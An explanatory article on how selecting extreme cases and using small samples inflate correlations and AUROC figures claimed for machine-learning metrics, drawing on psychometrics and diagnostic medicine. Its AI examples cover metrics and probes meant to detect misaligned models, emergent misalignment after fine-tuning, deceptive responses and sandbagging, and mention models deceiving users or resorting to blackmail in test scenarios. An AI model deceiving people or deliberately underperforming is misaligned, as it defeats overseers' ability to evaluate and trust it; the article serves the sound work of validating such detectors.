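# How extreme-group selection and small samples inflate claims that a machine-learning metric is predictive

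## What it means to say that a metric predicts something

In machine learning, a metric is a number that researchers compute for a model, part of a model or a piece of its output. Examples include benchmark scores, ratings of explanations and the outputs of probes (small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input). Most metrics matter because of what they may indicate about something harder to observe, such as how users will judge a model or whether it will behave safely once deployed. Researchers therefore often support a new metric by showing that it correlates with such an outcome.

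Psychologists call the outcome the criterion, and they have argued about this sort of evidence for about a century, because employers wanted to know whether aptitude tests predicted job success. AI researchers have lately borrowed their vocabulary. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines whether scores on commonsense benchmarks relate to how useful models are downstream, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examines whether AI agents' scores predict their performance in deployment. Many benchmarks come with little evidence of either kind. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons, and only about half came with an argument that they measured what they should.

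Take an invented claim of a familiar type: "our internal metric predicts misaligned behaviour, r = 0.9, six models." Misaligned behaviour means actions that go against what developers and users intend, such as deceiving them, and r is Pearson's correlation coefficient. Suppose that these are the data behind the claim:

| Model | Metric | Misaligned actions per 100 test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
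| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 |
| F | 9 | 15 |

Models A to E are ordinary release candidates from one laboratory. The laboratory fine-tuned model F to misbehave so there would be at least one clear case.

Some published correlations rest on fewer than six data points. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports correlations between 160 benchmark scores and 55 categories of human evaluation, each computed over four average scores. Two unrelated rankings of four items agree perfectly by chance one time in 24.

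### Four things the claim leaves out

A study's unit is whatever supplies one data point, and the claim does not make clear what that was. In the table, it is a model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) draws a parallel with school testing, with models as the test takers and data instances as the test items. Running ten thousand more episodes would make each model's figures steadier, but the study would still have only six models. In other studies, the unit is a fine-tuned copy of a model, a feature inside a network or a single text. A metric that identifies worrying texts within one model may not help identify which models are worrying.

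The outcome is also vague. "Misaligned behaviour" could mean blackmail in a fictional scenario, compliance with harmful requests or cheating on a coding task, and a person or program had to score it. If the outcome overlaps with the metric, a correlation between them is weak evidence that the metric is predictive. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm, a benchmark of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and a separate test of harmful compliance under jailbreak prompts. The paper does not treat this as evidence of general safety, because both tests measure much the same thing.

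The population of use also matters. It consists of the units to which people will apply the metric, as opposed to those on which they tested it. If the laboratory wants to screen its next release candidates, they will presumably resemble models A to E, and over those five models alone, r is 0.5.

Finally, a laboratory might use the metric to make a decision, such as ranking candidates, choosing which ones to examine by hand, or blocking any release that scores above some threshold. The table is of very little help in choosing that threshold. No model scored between 5 and 9, so cut-offs of 5.5 and 8.5 fit the data equally well.

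### Validity belongs to a use of a score

Predictive validity is how well a metric predicts an outcome for a stated use and population. Papers tend to leave out the use and the population. The standard US reference on the subject is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. Its 2014 chapter *Validity* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, and rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. Shepard (2016), an education researcher, stresses that this definition makes interpretation and use a single idea, so an evaluator cannot first establish what a score means and then treat its use as a separate matter.

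The three associations dropped "predictive validity" as the name of a separate type of validity and treat a correlation with an outcome as one kind of evidence among several. They also distinguish a predictive study, which collects the outcome later than the score, from a concurrent study, which collects both at about the same time. If the laboratory computed its metric and ran its behavioural tests on the same six finished models in the same week, its study was concurrent. Such a study can be informative, but it does not test whether a metric computed midway through training predicts the finished model's behaviour.

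A claim that a metric is predictive is incomplete unless it names the outcome being predicted. For example, Wang and colleagues combined two tests of static knowledge, MMLU and GPQA, into one score. That score had a rank correlation of +0.60 with success on multi-step retail tasks across 20 models, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios across 21 models.

Even a metric that predicts an outcome well may not justify a decision based on it. *Validity* describes a school district that tests children for kindergarten readiness and turns away the low scorers. The scores may well predict how children perform on kindergarten tasks, but turning away low scorers may not benefit anyone, since those children might gain the most from attending. To justify the policy, the district would need evidence that they do better under the alternative than in kindergarten. Similarly,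 a laboratory that retrains whichever models score high on its metric needs evidence that retraining helps those models, as well as evidence that they misbehave.

### Four coefficients and what they measure

Pearson's r measures how closely the points on a scatter plot follow a straight line. It is +1 when they all lie on a rising line, −1 when they all lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no straight-line trend. To compute it for the six models, we find each model's difference from the average metric (4) and from the average outcome (5), multiply the two differences, and add up the products. The sum is 65, of which Model F contributes 50. Dividing 65 by the square root of 40 × 130, the two sums of squared differences, gives 0.90.

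Spearman's ρ is the same calculation done on ranks. F still ranks first in both columns, but only one place ahead of E, however large its lead in the raw numbers. For the table, ρ is 0.71.

Kendall's τ is calculated from pairs of models, and six models make 15 pairs. In 12 of them, the model with the higher metric also misbehaves more often. In the other three (A and B, A and D, C and D), it misbehaves less often. Subtracting 3 from 12 and dividing by 15 gives a τ of 0.60.

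So 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 can all be correctly calculated from the same table. A laboratory that only wants to rank candidates should care most about τ or ρ. If it wants to forecast how often a model will misbehave, it needs the actual values, and must then consider that F accounts for most of the correlation.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when the outcome is a yes or a no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. Using it here requires a threshold for how many misaligned actions make a model "misaligned", and changing that threshold can change the AUROC even though the metric and the models stay the same. With a threshold of four or more, C, E and F are positive and the AUROC is 8 out of 9, or 0.89. With a threshold of ten, only F is positive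 and the AUROC is 1.0. With a threshold of three, it falls to 0.63.

### Why r is not a fixed property of a metric

The square of r has a convenient meaning. It is the share of the variation in the outcome that a straight line through the metric accounts for:

r² = explained variance / total variance = b²s² / (b²s² + e²)

Here b is the slope of the line (how much the outcome rises for each extra point of the metric), s is the standard deviation of the metric among the units tested, and e is the standard deviation of the scatter around the line. The slope and the scatter describe how the metric relates to the outcome. The spread s depends on which units the researchers tested, and a larger s gives a larger r.

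Suppose that each extra point on a metric goes with one more misaligned action per 100 episodes on average, and that the scatter around this line has a standard deviation of 2 actions. One team tests a set of similar models whose metric has a standard deviation of 1. Then r² is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and r is 0.45. A second team tests a more varied set, with a standard deviation of 4, so r² is 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8, and r is 0.89. The first team would probably report a weak metric and the second a strong one, even though the slope and scatter are the same in both sets.

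Yet the forecast for any single model typically misses by about 2 actions in both studies. Guessing the average would miss by about 4.5 actions in the varied set and about 2.2 in the narrow one, so the metric barely improves on that guess in the narrow set. A laboratory choosing among similar candidates is usually working with a narrow set.

*Correlation in restricted ranges of data* gives an example of the same effect outside AI. The correlation between height and weight in schoolchildren rises as the age range widens. Widening the range can also produce a useless correlation, such as one between shoe size and spelling ability.

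All this assumes that the slope and the scatter stay the same across the range. That assumption fails in the six-model table, where adding F to the other five models raises the slope from 0.5 to 1.6. A reader who has only r cannot tell whether a high value comes from a wide spread of scores, a steep slope or little scatter. The *Standards* accordingly prefer regression equations to correlations when a claim links particular scores to particular levels of the outcome, and they ask for information on how the relationship varies across score ranges.

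### Where the concern came from

Psychologists encountered this problem in hiring. An employer can observe job performance only among the people it hired, who are more alike than the applicants were. Bingham and Freyd (1926), in *Employment Psychology*, preferred to validate tests on new applicants, partly for this reason. They noted that in some occupations so many unsuited workers leave in the early weeks that those who remain are too alike to show whether a test works.

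In the best-known demonstration, the United States Army Air Forces put 1,036 men into pilot training during the Second World War regardless of their test scores (Thorndike, 1947, *Problems and Techniques*). The correlation between the men's composite aptitude score and whether they completed training was 0.64. Among the 136 men who would have met the admission standards in force at the end of the war, it was only 0.18. For one test, of physical coordination, the correlation fell from 0.40 to −0.03, so a psychologist who saw only the qualified men would have discarded the test. Thorndike cautioned that 136 cases were too few to take the exact values seriously, though the drop was plainly large.

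The Air Forces had to decide about every applicant, so for their purpose 0.64 was the true figure and 0.18 was distorted. An officer choosing among men who had already qualified would have had more use for the 0.18, imprecise as it was. Carretta and Ree (2000), in *Pilot Selection Methods*, take the pilot data as proof that researchers should always correct for such selection. They were answering Damos, who had argued that the uncorrected figure is more accurate because organisations never test a completely unscreened population. Much of that disagreement is about which population the test will be used on.

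### What pushes a correlation up or down

Range restriction means that the sample has a narrower spread than the population the metric will be used on, as with the 136 qualified pilots, and it usually lowers a correlation. Range enhancement means that the sample has a wider spread than that population, and it usually raises a correlation. Adding the deliberately misbehaving model F to five release candidates is range enhancement, and so is mixing tiny old models with large new ones when the real choice is among the large new ones.

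In an extreme-group design, researchers deliberately enhance the range by keeping only units with very high or very low values. In *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, Preacher, Rucker and colleagues trace an early use to the psychologist Alfred Binet, who in 1900 compared the five children considered most intelligent in a class of 32 with the six considered least intelligent. The design saves money when the outcome is expensive to measure, but it inflates r. If the laboratory had tested only A, B and F, it could have reported an r of 0.97.

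Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that would reappear if someone measured it again, or formally, true variance divided by observed variance. A metric that changes when researchers reword their prompts has low reliability, and so does an outcome that changes with the choice of judge. This noise usually lowers the correlation between metric and outcome, because nothing can predict the random part of a score. But noise shared by both can raise the correlation. For instance, if one AI judge supplies both the metric and the outcome, its quirks can push both scores in the same direction.

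Reliability also depends on spread, for the same reason that r does. For a hypothetical 15-item questionnaire, Preacher and colleagues calculated a reliability of 0.81 in the whole population, 0.42 in the middle half and 0.88 in the top and bottom quarters combined. A reliability figure from a varied set of models is therefore weak evidence of how consistently a metric separates similar ones.

Small samples can push a correlation up or down. Early in their study, with seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between two aspects of safety. Models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least +0.5 or at most −0.5. Researchers also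 choose which metrics to write up, so a metric that happened to have a correlation of 0.9 on six models is far more likely to reach readers than one that happened to have a correlation of 0.1.

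## Check whether extreme cases were selected, and work out how much that raised the correlation

Authors do not always say that they used an extreme-group design, so a reader may have to infer it from a description of the sample, such as "the top and bottom 50 features", or from a scatter plot with a cluster at each end and a gap in between. The gap can also appear when authors fine-tuned models on several doses of harmful data but plotted only the lowest and the highest.

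In alignment research, intermediate cases may be missing because researchers never created them. They train some models to show a trait and others to lack it, then check whether a metric tells them apart. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned some copies on correct answers and others on incorrect ones. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activations into many features, and found a "toxic persona" feature that activates strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in this feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned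 models from the aligned ones.

That result comes from two groups of models with very different training data. The researchers had also ranked 2.1 million features by how much each rose in nine of the misaligned models, so we should expect some separation. Better evidence that the feature matters is that strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced them.

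They then tested some intermediate cases by mixing correct and incorrect data. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the data was incorrect, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and at 75% for code. These results support Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues' suggestion to use the feature as an early warning. But a laboratory that used it to decide which models already misbehave might get false alarms from the same mixtures. Nobody could have seen the difference between these uses from the two original groups alone.

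Complexity measures have had a similar problem. These are numbers computed from a trained network that are supposed to indicate how much worse it will do on new data than on its training data. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) compared networks trained on correctly labelled images with networks trained on random labels, which teach nothing that carries over to new images. Complexity was always higher with random labels, and the paper took this as a sign that the measures could explain generalisation. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) warned in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that such artificial sets of models can mislead. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying ordinary settings such as depth and batch size, and tested over 40 measures. Many measures based on the size of the weights had negative correlations, so they ranked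 pairs of networks wrongly more often than rightly. Measures of sharpness, which is how easily small changes to the weights harm a network's performance, did best overall.

### How much the correlation rises

The size of the increase follows from the fact that r depends on spread. Put the metric and the outcome on scales where each has a standard deviation of 1 in the population of use. The slope of the line relating them is then r, and the scatter around the line has variance 1 − r². Suppose that researchers choose units by their metric scores alone, and that the metric's variance in their sample is u² times its variance in the population. If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the choice changes neither the slope nor the scatter. The outcome's variance in the sample is therefore

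r²u² + (1 − r²) = 1 + r²(u² − 1)

A correlation equals the slope times the metric's standard deviation, divided by the outcome's standard deviation. In the sample, that gives

r' = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

To use this, we need u². For a metric with a normal distribution, and a sample made of two equal tails that each hold a share p of the population beyond the cut-offs +c and −c,

u² = 1 + cφ(c)/p

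where φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c. The right-hand side is the average squared score in either tail. Because the two tails balance, the sample's mean is zero, so this average is also its variance. For the outer quarters, c is 0.674, φ(c) is 0.318 and p is 0.25, which gives a u² of 1.86.

| Units kept | u² | True r = 0.10 | True r = 0.30 | True r = 0.50 | True r = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
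| Outer thirds | 1.47 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Outer quarters | 1.86 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Outer tenths | 3.25 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Outer twentieths | 4.39 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

A metric with a true r of 0.30 accounts for 9% of the variation in the outcome, but appears to account for 24% when tested on only the outer tenths. *Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) points out that the increase in r is largest for middling correlations and shrinks towards 0 and 1. For the outer quarters, the increase never exceeds about 0.12. This agrees with simulations by Preacher and colleagues. *A latent variable model approach to estimating systematic bias* (Hauner, Zinbarg and Revelle, 2013) puts the increases in those simulations at between roughly 0 and 0.13 for outer thirds and quarters. For the outer tenths, the increase can reach 0.22.

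The calculation also runs backwards. A reader who knows r' and u² can recover the population figure:

r = r' / √(u² − r'²(u² − 1))

The formula lowers a reported correlation of 0.60 from the top and bottom tenths to 0.38. Karl Pearson published a version of it in 1903, and psychologists mainly use it to raise correlations from samples with too narrow a range of scores. Preacher and colleagues had not seen any recent extreme-group study use it to lower a correlation.

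Real studies often have unequal tails. Suppose that a laboratory compares models from the top tenth of a metric with models from the bottom half. The variance then depends on how many models it takes from each group as well as on the cut-offs. If the groups supply shares w₁ and w₂ of the sample, with means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂ in population units, then

u² = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₁w₂(m₁ − m₂)²

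If the laboratory keeps every model in both groups, there are five low scorers for every high scorer, u² is 1.24, and a true r of 0.30 becomes 0.33. If it takes ten models from each group, u² is 1.90 and r becomes 0.40, so most of the inflation here comes from making the groups equal in size.

The formula can also help with a single planted case. In the six-model table from the previous section, adding the deliberately misbehaving model F raised r from 0.5 to 0.90 and multiplied the metric's variance by 3.33. If F had followed the same pattern as the others, that extra spread would have raised r to about 0.73. The rest of the increase came from F having 15 misaligned actions, when the line fitted to the other models predicts 6 for its metric score.

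### When the formula gives the wrong answer

*Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of the validity figures published for the GRE (a graduate admissions test), argues that people who use range formulas rarely test the assumptions behind them. The formula above assumes a straight-line relation, equal scatter along the line, and selection on one variable only. The shortcut for u² also assumes a normal distribution, but a reader who has the actual scores can calculate both variances directly instead of using the shortcut.

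Many studies select on the outcome instead. A researcher who picks the best-behaved and worst-behaved models, or trains models to be one or the other, fixes how the outcome varies before measuring the metric. This inflates r by the same amount, because r treats the two variables alike, provided that u² now refers to the outcome's variance. Unlike selection on the metric, however, it also inflates the slope for predicting the outcome from the metric. With a true r of 0.30 and models from the outer tenths of the outcome, that slope is 0.81 instead of 0.30. Anyone who used that line for forecasting would expect a high-scoring model to misbehave far more than it does.

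Selecting extreme cases on both variables raises the correlation more than selecting on one. If researchers drop the middle half of the metric, a true r of 0.30 becomes 0.39. If they also drop the middle half of the outcome, it becomes 0.51. If they keep only "clear" examples, in which metric and outcome are both in the top quarter or both in the bottom quarter, even a metric unrelated to the outcome gets an r of 0.87. Researchers can do this without meaning to, for instance by discarding models whose behaviour "did not match their training" as failed runs. AUROC also rises when researchers score only clear-cut cases.

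Selecting extreme cases can also hide a curved relation. Suppose that models scoring 0 to 2 on a metric never misbehave and models scoring 8 to 10 misbehave in half of all test episodes. A straight line through the two clusters predicts that a model scoring 5 will misbehave in a quarter of episodes. But if misbehaviour sets in abruptly at a score of 7, the correct prediction is zero, and if it sets in at 3, the correct prediction is a half. The extreme-group data, and so the correlation, are identical in both cases. Preacher and colleagues warn that dropping the middle in effect forces a straight line on the data, and they advise against the design whenever a curve is a serious possibility. It is a serious possibility with fine-tuned models, because in the mixtures of secure and insecure code described above, misalignment stayed at zero over a wide range of doses and then appeared.

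The same caution applies to experiments in which researchers set the levels of a variable themselves. Preacher and colleagues give the example of a study that compares no distraction with a great deal of it. A standardised effect from that study describes only the two levels chosen. Similarly, if researchers fine-tune one set of models on 0% harmful data and another on 100%, an r computed across the two sets depends on their choice of percentages.

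### Is the middle less reliable?

Preacher and colleagues found that scores in the middle are usually more reliable than scores at the extremes, although some researchers drop the middle because they think scores there are mostly noise. In their 15-item questionnaire from the previous section, reliability within either outer quarter was only 0.35, lower than in the middle half. Reliability is high for the two quarters combined because the groups are far apart.

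Extreme scores also tend to move closer to the average on a second measurement. Preacher and colleagues simulated 1,000 people taking a test twice, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two sittings. About a quarter of the people who scored in the top or bottom quarter the first time scored in the middle half the second time. At a correlation of 0.80, which they consider more realistic for much of psychology, nearly a third did. A paper that sorts models into "high" and "low" groups on one run of a noisy metric would probably sort some of them differently on the next run.

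### What the design is good for

The argument for selecting extreme groups is that it saves money. Suppose the metric takes seconds to compute, but measuring the outcome takes days of expert testing for each model. A laboratory that can afford to test 20 models wants to choose the 20 that give it the best chance of detecting any relationship between the two.

The power of such a test, its chance of detecting a real relation, depends on r/√(1 − r²) multiplied by the square root of the number of units. Replacing r with the inflated r' multiplies this quantity by exactly u. Preacher and colleagues give the same factor, which they trace to a 1975 paper by Alf and Abrahams, and their simulations support it, with the largest gains in power in small samples. Testing n units from the outer quarters is about as informative as testing 1.86n units chosen at random, and testing 20 models from the outer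 tenths is about as informative as testing 65 chosen at random. To find those 20, the laboratory would need to screen 100 models. Screening that many units is easy when they are texts or features but often impossible when they are models.

Selecting extreme cases increases the power to detect a correlation, and this increase does not come from false positives. *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources*, which defends the method for expensive brain scans, points out that if the true correlation is zero, selecting on the metric leaves it at zero on average. The article acknowledges that the method overestimates non-zero correlations and asks researchers to say so when they publish. The overestimate is larger than usual when only significant results are published.

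None of this helps researchers who measured the outcome for everyone and then deleted the middle, because they have already paid for the measurements. Deleting the middle half of a normally distributed sample leaves about 93% of the information, and keeping only the top and bottom tenths leaves 65%, yet r rises in both cases. Preacher and colleagues call this "post hoc subgrouping" and see no clear advantage in it.

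Researchers who use extreme groups sometimes appeal to a rule that each group should contain 27% of the people screened. The figure was known from earlier work on choosing test questions, and the best-known treatment of it for this design is by Feldt (1961), in *The use of extreme groups*. He considered a researcher who has screened a fixed number of people and will compare the average outcome in a high group and a low group. Taking more extreme groups widens the gap between them but leaves fewer people to measure. Here is the trade-off for 100 people and a normally distributed metric:

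| Share in each group | People measured | Gap between groups, in standard deviations of the metric | Gap × √(people measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 1.60 | 16.0 |
| 27% | 54 | 2.45 | 18.0 |
| 10% | 20 | 3.51 | 15.7 |

When the correlation is weak, power rises with the value in the last column, which is highest at 27%. Comparing the outer groups therefore works better than splitting everyone at the median, even though it leaves out 46 people. *Using the Extreme Groups Strategy When Measures Are Not Normally Distributed* (Fowler, 1992) reports that the best share falls slightly as the correlation gets stronger, to 23% when it is 0.8. Fowler simulated nine shapes of distribution, some badly skewed, and found that about the same share worked for all but a flat one, where smaller groups did better. Unequal groups did not reliably help with skewed data.

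Taking only the extremes does better than the median split in the table because the split reduces each score to "high" or "low". If researchers keep the actual scores, an ordinary correlation across all 100 people works better than any version that drops some of them. If they do take only the extremes, correlating the actual scores works better than comparing two averages.

An example from Fowler shows that choosing more extreme cases can raise the expected r while lowering the power. An organisation has rated 40 employees and wants to know whether a test is related to their ratings, where the true correlation is 0.36. If it tests the 12 best and the 12 worst, it has a 54% chance of a significant result. If it tests only the four best and the four worst, the chance drops to 36%, but the expected r, by the formula above, rises from about 0.44 to about 0.57.

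He also describes an early validation of an anxiety questionnaire, in which the psychologist Kendall had clinicians assess the highest and lowest scorers among 93 people. The difference in clinical ratings was not significant at the usual threshold with 27% of the people in each group (p = 0.083), but it was with 13% in each group (p = 0.001). Fowler thinks the skewed scores may explain this. The example also shows how much a result can depend on the cut-off, which is why readers should want to know whether researchers chose it before seeing the outcome.

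### Why neither defence supports quoting r

The 27% rule is meant to give a test power to detect a relation, not to estimate the size of the correlation. Feldt wanted researchers to use extreme groups only to establish that a relation existed. He thought the method was "almost certain to be abused" because it would tempt experimenters to exaggerate trivial results.

The other defence is that the slope remains unbiased when researchers select on the metric and the relation is a straight line. This is correct and a good reason to report the slope, but it does not make r unbiased. In the previous section's example, the same slope gave an r of 0.89 in a varied set of models, which an extreme-group sample resembles, and 0.45 in a narrow one.

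Researchers who need more rare cases can sample one end more heavily and still keep everyone else in the study. Hauner and colleagues simulated this for psychiatric research, where even common disorders affect a small part of the population. They made the outcome a disorder affecting 5% of people and drew people from the top quarter of a risk factor at up to eight times the rate of the other quarters. Effect sizes hardly changed, and if anything fell slightly. This is partly because they used unstandardised regression coefficients, which behave like slopes, and partly because sampling one end more heavily has little effect on the spread. For a normally distributed risk factor, drawing from the top quarter at four times the rate of the others raises the variance by only 7%, and at eight times the rate the variance falls. So r would also have changed very little, and much less than if the middle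 had been dropped.

### What to ask the authors for

A reader who suspects an extreme-group design should first ask for the metric's full distribution, including every unit the researchers screened but left out. A histogram is enough to estimate u² and correct r if the assumptions are reasonable. If the metric will be used on a population that differs from the screened pool, the formula should use the variance in the population of use. It also helps to know whether the researchers selected on the metric, the outcome or both, and when they chose the cut-offs.

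They should also report the slope in its original units, such as misaligned actions per point, with its uncertainty and the typical distance of an observation from the line. A laboratory could then work out how well the metric would predict the behaviour of its own models. Authors who selected cases on the outcome cannot present the slope as unbiased, and a fresh sample chosen without regard to behaviour would be more useful than any correction.

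The most useful request is for results from the middle of the range. Authors who deleted the intermediate units already have these results. Others could measure the outcome for ten or twenty such units, or train a few models on intermediate doses, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues did. The correlation there shouldn't be expected to be high, because the middle is narrow. If a metric's true r is 0.50 and all the assumptions hold, the expected r within the middle half is only 0.21. A better test is whether the intermediate units scatter evenly around the line that the authors drew through the extremes. If most of them fall on one side, the relation is curved, and neither the reported r nor the corrected one reliably indicates how the metric will perform on ordinary cases.

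## Check how the test examples were chosen: classifiers, AI judges and explanation scores

Many metrics apply to texts instead of whole models. A deception probe scores each response, an AI judge compares two answers, and an automated explanation score depends on how well a description fits a set of excerpts. Intermediate cases are plentiful, but researchers tend to leave them out because people disagree about how to label them, or because a random sample would contain hardly any clear positives. Leaving them out has the same effect as selecting extreme models, but the result is usually reported as high accuracy or a high AUROC, so readers may not think to ask about the range of examples.

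Suppose that deceptiveness is a matter of degree, running from plain honesty through evasive wording to outright lies, and that a probe's score has a correlation of 0.5 with it. Both have normal distributions. If researchers count the more deceptive half of all responses as positive and the other half as negative, then

AUROC = ½ + (2/π) arcsin(r/√2)

with the arcsine in radians. For an r of 0.5, this is 0.73. If they compare only the most deceptive tenth with the most honest tenth, a good approximation is

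AUROC ≈ Φ(√2 · rm / √(1 − r² + r²v))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and m and v are the mean and variance of the degree within the top tenth (1.755 and 0.169). The AUROC is now about 0.92, although nothing about the probe has changed.

| Responses compared | True r = 0.3 | True r = 0.5 | True r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half with lower half | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
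| Outer quarters | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Outer tenths | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Testing only on extreme examples also raises accuracy. If the researchers call every response with an above-average probe score deceptive, the probe with an r of 0.5 correctly classifies about 67% of all responses and 84% of those in the outer tenths. On the middle half of responses, split at the median, its AUROC is only 0.60. A laboratory that has already caught the blatant lies by other means would mostly use the probe on responses like these.

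AUROC depends on which cases are in each group, but not on the ratio of positives to negatives. Making the groups equal in size, which inflated r in the previous section, therefore has no effect on AUROC.

### Severe cases and healthy controls

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias, because a study's patients may cover only part of the spectrum of an illness. A test that distinguishes very sick people from healthy volunteers may do much worse on patients at a clinic, many of whom have mild symptoms or a different disease that looks similar.

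One way to estimate the bias is to compare studies of the same test that recruited patients differently. Analysts usually compare the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. They divide the ratio from studies with a suspect design by the ratio from the others. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, a result above 1 means the suspect design overestimates accuracy.

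In 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests, the odds ratio was 3.0 times as high when researchers compared diseased patients with a separate control group as when they tested an ordinary clinical population. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 2.0 to 4.5. In a later analysis of 487 studies, the figure was 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but only five studies had that design and the interval was 0.6 to 37.

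For example, a test that gives the right answer for 80% of people with a disease and 80% of people without it has an odds ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. Multiplying that by 3.0 is equivalent to raising both percentages to about 87%, and multiplying it by 4.9 is equivalent to raising them to about 90%.

The size of the bias varies widely between tests. The five studies behind the 4.9 covered only two tests, and the overestimate was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection but much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. Some reviews find no overestimate. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, leaving out four studies with control groups made little difference, and the remaining five gave a specificity (the share of people without the disease who correctly test negative) of 0.99. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence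 for Osteonecrosis* reports an AUROC of 0.96 in eight studies with healthy controls and 0.97 in four whose controls had other diseases. Those two sets of studies may differ in other ways, but there is clearly no standard correction that a reader can apply for a study's design.

It is better to ask for results on difficult negatives. For a deception probe, a plain factual answer is like a healthy volunteer in a medical study, while an honest mistake or a lie told by a character in a story might be like a patient with a similar disease. A study whose only negatives are plain factual answers cannot show whether the probe detects deception or just falsehood.

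Selection can also reduce apparent accuracy. In the analysis of 487 studies, the odds ratio was about half as high in studies that recruited patients because a doctor had referred them for the test as in studies that recruited them based on their symptoms. Doctors may not refer the most obvious cases, whether sick or well, which would restrict the range, as with the qualified pilots.

### Dropping ties and disputed items

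An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs in place of people. Researchers validate it by measuring how often it agrees with human raters, and the figure depends on what they do with ties. Suppose that people compare 100 pairs of answers, prefer one answer in 60 pairs and call the other 40 ties. A judge then gives these verdicts:

| Human verdict | Judge agrees | Judge picks the other answer | Judge calls a tie where people did not | Judge picks a winner where people saw a tie |
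|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preference (60 pairs) | 45 | 9 | 6 | – |
| Tie (40 pairs) | 12 | – | – | 28 |

The judge agrees with people on 57 of the 100 pairs, or 57%. If the researchers drop the pairs that people called ties, agreement rises to 45 out of 60, or 75%. If they also drop the six remaining pairs that the judge called ties, agreement rises to 45 out of 54, or 83%.

Part of this rise occurs because random guessing agrees more often when there are fewer verdicts: a third of the time with three and half the time with two. The judge still looks better with two verdicts after we allow for this, since its 57% is just over a third of the way from guessing to perfect agreement and its 83% is two-thirds of the way.

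In the normal model above, dropping near-ties similarly raises an AI judge's agreement with people. If the judge's preference has a correlation of 0.5 with the strength of people's preference, the judge agrees with them on 67% of pairs. Agreement rises to 76% if the researchers drop the half of the pairs where people's preference is weakest. Keeping only the items on which several raters were unanimous has much the same effect, since people are more likely to be unanimous when the difference is large.

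Ties have no right answer, so dropping them is reasonable when testing whether the judge can recognise a clearly better answer. But when a laboratory uses the judge to replace people, the ties are still there. If the judge tends to pick the longer of two equally good answers, those picks will count towards a model's win rate like any others. Authors should therefore report agreement over all pairs, with a tie as a possible verdict, alongside agreement on clear preferences, and say how many pairs they dropped to get the second figure.

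### Deception probes: a new domain or harder cases?

A classifier can also do badly on clear-cut new examples because they come from a different kind of situation. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on honest and deceptive responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in role-playing scenarios, then tested it on three other sets of responses. Its AUROC was 0.874 on a set about insider trading, 0.706 on another set and 0.606 on a set about sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse than one could.

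The low figure for sandbagging might mean that the probe had learned something specific to role-play, or that sandbagging is hard for any probe to detect. To find out, we need to know how well a probe trained on sandbagging can detect it. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on each of the three test sets and scored it on held-out responses from the same set. The AUROC was 0.869 for sandbagging and at least 0.936 for both insider-trading sets. So sandbagging does seem somewhat harder to detect, by about 0.07 or 0.08, but the change of domain accounts for a much larger drop, from 0.869 to 0.606. The comparison is approximate because the probes trained on the test sets used only 100 directions in the model's activations, while the original probe used all of them.

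Yoo and Skapars also searched for a small set of directions on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer well. With 8 to 15 directions, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.832 on sandbagging. The search used labels from the test domains, so they treat these figures as an upper bound. Still, the results show that the role-playing data contained a signal that transfers, although the original probe had relied on other cues.

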